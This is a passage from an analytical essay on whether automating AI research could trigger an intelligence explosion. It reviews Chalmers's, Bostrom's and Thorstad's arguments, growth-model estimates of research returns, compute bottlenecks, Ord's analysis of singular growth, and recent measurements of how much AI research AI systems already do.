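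Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further than Bach. They think the usual picture, in which a single machine improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent than anyone, is almost certainly wrong. Human intelligence is already collective, they argue, so it isn't clear what "human scale" means for a single mind. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from language, writing and institutions, which let people combine what they knew, not from better individual brains. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy his records helped to run. They expect the next leap to come from large, mixed societies of people and AI agents, in which an agent can split into copies, give each a part of the problem and combine the results.

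The history is good evidence that organisation alone can add a great deal of ability, and it supports the main claim about copying, since people achieved far more together without any change in the design of their brains. Evans and colleagues also cite their own work on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often reads like a debate between people with different views, and when the researchers encouraged this, the models did better on hard problems. This is weaker evidence for societies of agents, because each debate took place inside one model. It could equally show that a single machine can have many of the benefits of a group.

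Their view also gives a reason to doubt that copying alone would be enough. They want engineers to work as hard on institutions for agents, with defined roles like those of judge and jury, as on the agents themselves. A million copies with no way to divide the work or settle disagreements might achieve little. In Trammell's terms, such institutions would raise the number of researchers who could usefully work at once.

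Evans and colleagues also insist that people will remain part of these societies. This fits current practice, since OpenAI's researchers still choose which ideas to pursue, but it is less clear why it would continue once a machine equalled people at every part of the work. If a laboratory had 1,000 human researchers and the equivalent of 20 million machine ones, the people would do about one 20,000th of the work. They might still set the laboratory's goals, but they could check only a tiny fraction of its work themselves.

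## Whether better machines would keep making better machines

If a laboratory of copied researchers designed a machine slightly better than themselves, Chalmers's induction could start from there. But it relies on the proportionality thesis, under which a gain in intelligence always brings at least as large a percentage gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. He thought this thesis was the most promising target for critics of his argument.

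His own evidence for the thesis was brief. He suggested that Alan Turing's capacity for design was only a little greater than an average person's, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that the thesis would still hold after fifty rounds of improvement. Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without designing any computers, and it isn't obvious that the computers he designed could design anything themselves.

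Both objections seem right. They leave the thesis without evidence, though, which isn't the same as showing that it is false.

### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom split the question into two parts. Optimization power is his term for the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort it takes to produce one more unit of improvement. Then:

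rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Once machines do the designing, optimization power (the effort put into improving them) grows as they improve. Suppose it grows in proportion to their intelligence. If recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving them further) stays the same, intelligence doubles at regular intervals, like money earning compound interest. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

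Yudkowsky asked much the same question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), in terms of the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind invests thought in improving its own thinking, and can then reinvest the improved thinking. An explosion occurs if these investments make later ones yield more. Both versions are easier to work with than Chalmers's "always" because they let the returns vary from one round to the next.

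Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, once engineers had emulated a brain, they could quickly simplify the program to make it run faster, and a machine trained on a small collection of text could go on to read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible, but points out that the first improvements to any new technology tend to be easy; a machine that had already read the Library of Congress would not gain as much from reading it again.

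Bostrom also took an example from hardware, assuming that computers had doubled in capacity about every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. In his model, where the machines supply more of the effort as they improve, their intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. But the industry had to increase its design effort enormously to keep the historical doublings coming, as Harris explains in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper.

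### Why ideas get harder to find

Bloom and colleagues measured that increase in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Chip makers needed about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up that pace.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish near the surface are caught first, and the remaining ones are deeper and harder to catch. Drug research seems to fit this pattern. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars that companies spent on research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%.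 Thorstad argues that machine researchers would meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

The chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If the chips had done the research themselves, with twice as many transistors meaning twice as much research, effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress would have sped up.

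Real chips don't do research, and Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues counted all research spending, including equipment, so the return on researchers alone would be lower. But the example shows that falling productivity stops a feedback loop only if difficulty grows faster than the supply of effort.

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than it has.

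This is a good objection to anyone who forecasts intelligence by extending a graph of hardware, but it depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. For machines that design machines, the useful quantity is how much research they can do, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

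Thorstad adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process, as in Amdahl's law. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can suddenly start building all of them thousands of times faster. Physics also sets limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These obstacles apply mostly to hardware, so a laboratory could still improve its software on the computers it already had. Most recent work on the feedback loop is about this possibility. Thorstad suggests that software may also be close to its limits after decades of work on search algorithms and neural networks, but he doesn't estimate how much room is left.

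Rapid growth can also end. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued. The United Nations now expects the population to level off during this century, and Thorstad cites a projection of about 11 billion by 2100. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion therefore has to explain why growth would stay fast for long enough to produce one.

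He argues only against the hypothesis that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks its defenders haven't given strong enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. He grants that falling productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. A machine that equalled people might need to go only slightly further to surpass them. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI systems' abilities enough in a short time to matter for safety.

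### The standard growth model

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 in which growing effort competes with growing difficulty. Researchers now apply a version of it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software, such as how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
- E is effective research labour, whether people or machines supply it.
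- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, because they often duplicate each other's work, twice as many make it only about 41% faster.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

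The condition for an explosion follows in four steps:

1. Suppose that machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If they make the software twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many machine researchers. So E is proportional to A, or E = kA, where k is a constant.
2. Replacing E with kA gives dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
3. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k^λ × A^(λ−β).
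4. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, it stays the same, and if λ is smaller, it falls.

Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the long run, software quality doubles r times for each doubling of research effort, so r was about 5 in the chip example.

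The first step is simplest if software improves by needing less computing power to do the same work. If it improves by becoming more capable, the same formula holds only if its research ability rises in proportion to A. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable.

Here, r always means the ratio, but Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β in the second step. Both equal 1 at the threshold but differ elsewhere. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.4.

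The table below shows how long software quality would take to double ten times, a roughly thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 23% longer | about 11 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the same | just under 4 years |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | about 17 months |

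In the first row, progress keeps slowing, but the software still becomes a thousand times better in about eleven years. If r is below 1, there is no explosion in this model, but machines that equalled people could still exceed them later.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three kinds of AI software. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, and software quality by existing estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for the same performance had fallen. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates.

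The estimates are very uncertain. A 90% credible interval should have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model and data are sound. The intervals run from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. The last two include values below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, by Erdil and colleagues. Chess has unusually good data because the ratings of chess programs give a detailed record of their progress.

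Chan and colleagues averaged the three fields' results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and worked out how quickly progress would accelerate if machines did all the research. Each doubling of software quality would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling would take about 76% as long. If the first took 4.5 months, their estimate for today, the second would take about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

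Continuing the sum gives the absurd result that infinitely many more doublings would fit into the next two months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

The figure of 17 months is also uncertain because it depends on the difference between λ and β. Ho and Whitfill say their data can't establish either number well and are better suited to estimating the ratio between them. They also call a λ above 1 unrealistic, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold increase would take about 32 months. So the estimates are better evidence that progress would accelerate than of how quickly it would accelerate.

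The true value of r could be lower than these estimates. AI companies' computing power grew very quickly during the years they cover, and some software improvements are useful mainly on large computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If the supply of computers stopped growing, improvements like this might be harder to find.

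It could also be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, such as better software for using tools. Paper counts also miss ideas from other fields. Language models often use "residual connections", for example, which owe a lot to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that if academic research were included, measured effort would grow more slowly, and each doubling of effort would have produced more progress than they estimated.

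They also tried a more direct measure, using OpenAI's resources since late 2022. OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency only tripled each year, which puts r at about 0.96. With evidence like this, nobody can say with much confidence whether the true value is above or below 1.

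### Computing power for experiments

The model so far assumes that extra researchers can do useful work without extra computers. But AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so if a laboratory gained a million machine researchers, the main effect might be more experiments waiting for the same chips.

Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which more labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. Because computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort, they divide every estimate of r by three. This lowers their central estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the level needed for an explosion.

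Whether this adjustment is too large or too small depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of the other. If it is 0, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages, the companies bought much more of it for each researcher, which suggests that one can replace the other. The estimate was 2.58. If it is right, a shortage of computing power would not prevent an explosion as long as r was above 1.

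Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which a laboratory needs experiments close to the scale of its largest models. OpenAI reportedly spent about a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024. If it could learn what it needed from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest training run, it could afford about 333 of them. Each experiment costs more as the largest models grow. Better algorithms don't solve this problem, because they increase what a laboratory can do with its research and training computers in the same proportion.

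In this second model the elasticity was estimated at −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, researchers can't substitute for experiments, and a million extra researchers would add very little without more experiments. An explosion could then happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could cause one without machines' help. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

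The data aren't good enough to decide between the two models. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that the one-to-three ratio of research to training applied to every company in every year. This is a particular problem for the second model, because it implies that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed.

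Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test, which supports the second model. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small experiments, and might learn to do it better. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would be a much more direct test than studying company accounts.

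Even a strict limit might leave room for a large acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson applies one formula for combining researchers and computing power. Under that formula, with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers and no more computers, software would improve only about 30 times faster than now. At that speed, a year's progress would take about 12 days. The figure depends on how well today's laboratories balance people and computers. If the laboratories are now short of researchers, adding researchers could speed up the work by a larger factor.

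Laboratories could also run short of computing power or data to train new models, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies would then have to rely more on practice problems and other data that machines produce.

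### Tasks that resist automation

Machines might also be unable to do some parts of AI research. By Amdahl's law, if people still did a tenth of the work at today's speed, research could never go more than ten times faster. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work.

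But that limit rises if people's share of the work keeps shrinking. If the share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit rises from ten times faster to a hundred times faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) explore this idea in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models an economy where discoveries in one field help researchers in others. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, growth can still be explosive in principle if machines take over both software and hardware research quickly enough, even though some tasks are slow to automate. This result comes from a model, and nobody yet has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will delay the rest.

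Tadepalli tries to measure whether automation is fast enough. He starts from a problem with the standard model, which represents all researchers by a single quantity and so treats a large number of poor ones as equal to a few good ones. In that model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He therefore separates two kinds of progress:

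- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, on the tasks it can already do.

Suppose that research consists of 100 equally important tasks and AI can do 60. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its 60 tasks almost at once, but people still have to do the other 40. If only capability improves, AI might be able to do 99 tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of them. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and in Tadepalli's model an explosion requires both to be above 1.

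He estimates that AI's efficiency, meaning the work it can do with the same computing power, grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" that the non-profit METR measures when it tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets machines take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. On these figures, the return on capability is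 3.45, well above 1.

That calculation assumes that longer tasks are always harder for machines and that METR's 96 tasks are a fair guide to AI research as a whole. The first assumption is doubtful. An experienced researcher might need only a few minutes to see that a project isn't worth pursuing, and a machine that could write code for a week might still get that decision wrong.

Every number in the calculation is uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, producing an explosion. In another 37%, only efficiency fell short. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on the ranges he chose.

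He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Published estimates also disagree more about efficiency than about any other input. One estimate, based on the prices of openly available models, puts efficiency growth at about 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, implies about 9% a year. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in his model.

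Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so if Whitfill and Wu's second model is correct, an explosion is much less likely than his simulations suggest. He also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so his model can't describe what would happen if machines did everything. And it treats a machine with better research judgment than any human as merely more efficient at that task. If one excellent decision about what to study can be worth more than a thousand competent ones, the model could seriously understate what such a machine would add.

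AI systems already improve AI systems a little. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut language models' training time by 1%. It would take about 70 improvements of that size to halve the time. Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, conclude that the gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to cause an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

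## How quickly the step beyond human level could happen

Even if better machines keep making better machines, the step from equalling people to surpassing them could take anywhere from the days that Vinge wondered about to the decades that Chalmers allowed. Recent forecasts mostly concern events along the way, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists two. In a 2025 study, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave a median 8% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while AI experts gave 20%. (Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software.) In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

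Writers also disagree about what the fast version would look like. Chan and colleagues call it an intelligence explosion if years of progress arrive in months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would arrive every year. That would be an explosion only by Chan and colleagues' definition.

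### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave a simple example of infinite growth in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

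2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling uses up half of the time that remains, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. In those two minutes, somebody would have to design a new chip, equip a factory, make the chips and install them.

Ord calls the time needed for one pass through such a loop the "generation time", and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it. The table shows how Solomonoff's example changes if each generation must take at least three months.

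| Doubling | Total speed-up | Time elapsed, no minimum | Time elapsed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 4th | 16 | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5th | 32 | 3.88 years | 4 years |
| 10th | about 1,000 | just under 4 years | 5.25 years |
| 20th | about 1 million | just under 4 years | 7.75 years |

With the minimum doubling time, the computers never become infinitely fast. From the fourth doubling onwards, they get sixteen times faster every year, which is ordinary exponential growth, though at a rate no industry has ever sustained. They still become a million times faster in less than eight years.

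### When growth becomes infinite

The standard growth model treats improvement as continuous, and if r stays above 1, growth in the model always becomes infinite by some date. Ord calls this singular growth and doubts that anyone in the field expects it literally. A formula that goes to infinity might still describe the early part of an explosion well, just as an exponential formula describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

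Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. One of Ord's examples is dA/dt = A log A, where A is the number of AI researchers. It would apply if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew. The percentage growth rate would rise forever, but A would be finite on every date.

In a continuous model this is a rare case, but Ord shows that it becomes the normal one if improvements arrive in separate steps, as new AI models do. He writes the process as:

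A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Here A(n) is the system's ability after n generations, f(A(n)) is the amount the next generation adds, and T(n) is the time the nth generation takes.

Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each model's ability is the square of the last one's. Starting from 2, ability rises to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than 4 billion. It doubles once in the first year and sixteen times in the fifth, so the doubling time falls from a year to about three weeks. But ability never becomes infinite, because by any date the company has released a finite number of models, each adding a finite amount. The same is true if the time between generations shrinks but never falls below some minimum, such as a week, which would allow at most 52 generations a year.

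Generation times can shrink towards zero without infinitely many generations fitting into a finite time. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a hundred generations take about five years and a million take about fourteen. The total time grows without limit as generations are added.

Ord proves that growth of this stepwise kind is singular only if it meets two conditions:

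- **The Zeno condition.** All the generation times, added together, come to a finite total: T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … < ∞. The name refers to the Greek philosopher Zeno, who imagined a runner covering half the distance to the finish, then half of what was left, and so on.
- **The boundlessness condition.** The gains, added together, exceed every limit: ΔA(0) + ΔA(1) + ΔA(2) + … = ∞, where ΔA(n) = A(n+1) − A(n).

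Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, ability is multiplied by 2^A in every generation, but the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first. The generation times have no finite total, so growth is not singular. In another, each generation adds only 1/n to ability, but the nth takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first. These times are just short enough to meet the Zeno condition, so ability becomes infinite by a definite date.

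Knowing whether growth is singular helps very little in predicting the first decade, which is what most people want to know about. Suppose the first generation takes a year and ability starts at 1. In the example where ability never becomes infinite, it passes a 600-digit number in just over two years. In the example where it does become infinite, that takes about 101 years, and after fifty years ability has risen only to about 70.

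### From acceleration to levelling off

Since Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum, he suggests that an explosion might go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so each generation takes less time and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
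4. The system approaches some ceiling, and progress slows to a stop.

The third phase depends on each generation improving on the last by the same percentage. If each one added a fixed amount instead, ability would rise in a straight line. The fourth phase could begin before the third if the room for improvement ran out first.

Exceeding human intelligence might not need most of this. If a machine equals the best AI researchers and helps to build a clearly better model, the step from equal to superior takes one generation, perhaps several months. Chalmers would count that as very soon, even if the next generation brought no further gain.

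### Steps that take time

How quickly one generation of AI could produce the next depends on which part of the process the AI is improving. An agent can rewrite the instructions and tools in its own harness in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly because the model stays the same. Better methods for a model's main training take months to develop, and he thinks replacing the machines that print the finest patterns on today's chips could take decades.

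The longest single step in software research appears to be the main training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. They say a laboratory could shorten the wait by continuing to improve a model it has already trained, for example by giving it more practice problems, or by making training more efficient, so that a model of a given ability needs a shorter run. They add that nobody has direct evidence of how much time either method would save.

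A laboratory can't use the same efficiency gain both to train faster and to train a better model, though. If it makes training ten times more efficient, it can train a model as good as its current one in nine days instead of ninety, or a better one in the same ninety days. An intelligence explosion needs better models, so the laboratory would have to use at least part of the gain to improve the model, and that part wouldn't shorten training.

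In the estimate that progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months of full automation, the ninth doubling of software quality takes only about two weeks. If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month training run, each run would have to deliver about six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, to keep up that pace. The pace is easier to believe if many of the improvements can be applied directly to existing models.

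People cause delays too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more of the company's code, the staff reviewing it became the bottleneck. A company could have machines review the code instead, but it would then know less about what it was building. Politics could also slow the supply of computers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

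### How much of the research AI does now

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. They doubled about every seven months at first and, according to Chan and colleagues, have doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the faster trend continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could do tasks that take an expert several months.

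The forecast depends heavily on which trend continues. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to about 500, or three months of full-time work, requires five doublings, which would take 15 months at the recent pace and nearly three years at the earlier one. METR's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, and METR warns against using its current test to estimate anything longer, so it can't yet check the part of the trend that matters most for research projects. Ord notes that even an unlimited horizon would show only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

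In September 2026 Anthropic published an index to measure AI's part in each kind of research work, on a scale from 0 (no involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at level 5.

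Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages of July 2026 and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the model assigning the levels may overrate it too. A constant bias would affect the 26% more than the rise since February, and a rise that large is hard to explain by bias alone.

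If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe that it was going twice as fast.

That may seem odd, because Anthropic's staff had estimated that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. But people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and some of the time they save may go into work of little value. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which more productive staff don't supply. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a fortyfold gain. *If Mythos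 actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this much too pessimistic and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster. The disagreement matters a great deal, because the fourfold gain staff already report is close to five times but far from forty.

In September, OpenAI announced in its *Research acceleration* post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and it acknowledges in the same post how often people had to step in on tasks of only four to eight hours. Such a system is useful, but it doesn't equal the researchers who supervise it.

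### Two research questions that agents couldn't answer

Most tests of AI research use tasks that a computer can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to a researcher's job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it learned from. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

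Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the resulting papers as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. One scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

Engineering problems did not hold the agents back. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for a few practical matters, such as fixing a bug in the harness and extending the deadline. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas were also much like those of the human authors.

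The agents then gave up on the good ideas too soon. The one working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial data sets, got poor results and moved on to something less interesting. One tried a few signals inside a model and, when they didn't work, concluded that no such signal would. Both spent less than half of their budgets for model use.

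The agents could also have known that their papers were weak. Kirgis and colleagues had them send drafts to an AI reviewer, which rejected every one and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents added caveats when they should have started again. These reviews might be good news for automating research, because a reliable reviewer could provide the score needed for training. But since both papers were bad, nobody knows whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

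Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred the methods they had chosen themselves. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't limited to one model, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues also question how much of the work inside AI companies is open-ended in this way. If most of it is improving a known score, agents could speed it up a lot without this kind of judgment.

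Some evidence on judgment points the other way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during research, in which Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But choosing a good next step may be easier than noticing, three days into a project, that the whole approach has failed.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

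Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of software efficiency on AI ability > 1

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The three parts are:

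- **Return to research.** Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- **Effect of software efficiency on AI ability.** They estimate this at 6.5, which means that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
- **Effect of AI ability on research.** Almost no direct evidence exists, so they work out how large it would have to be.

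Those seven points would have to raise research effort nearly threefold, or about 15% per point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

To see whether AI has reached that threshold, they look at the 16 points gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start of that period and quadrupled it by the end, productivity rose by about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold of 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold increase. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

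Better data could change the conclusion in either direction. The tripling of software efficiency covers only a model's main training, while an estimate that covers every kind of software improvement puts the growth at tenfold a year. With that figure and no other change, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% they calculated. But the 9% relies on a fourfold gain they think is very likely an overestimate. Research effort may also be growing much faster now than they assumed, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return and a higher threshold.

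Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. Suppose half the cost of training comes from inefficient code and half from a process that AI can't improve. AI could cut the first half almost to nothing, and training would still cost about half as much as before. Progress would accelerate and then slow down, even if intelligence were not close to any limit.

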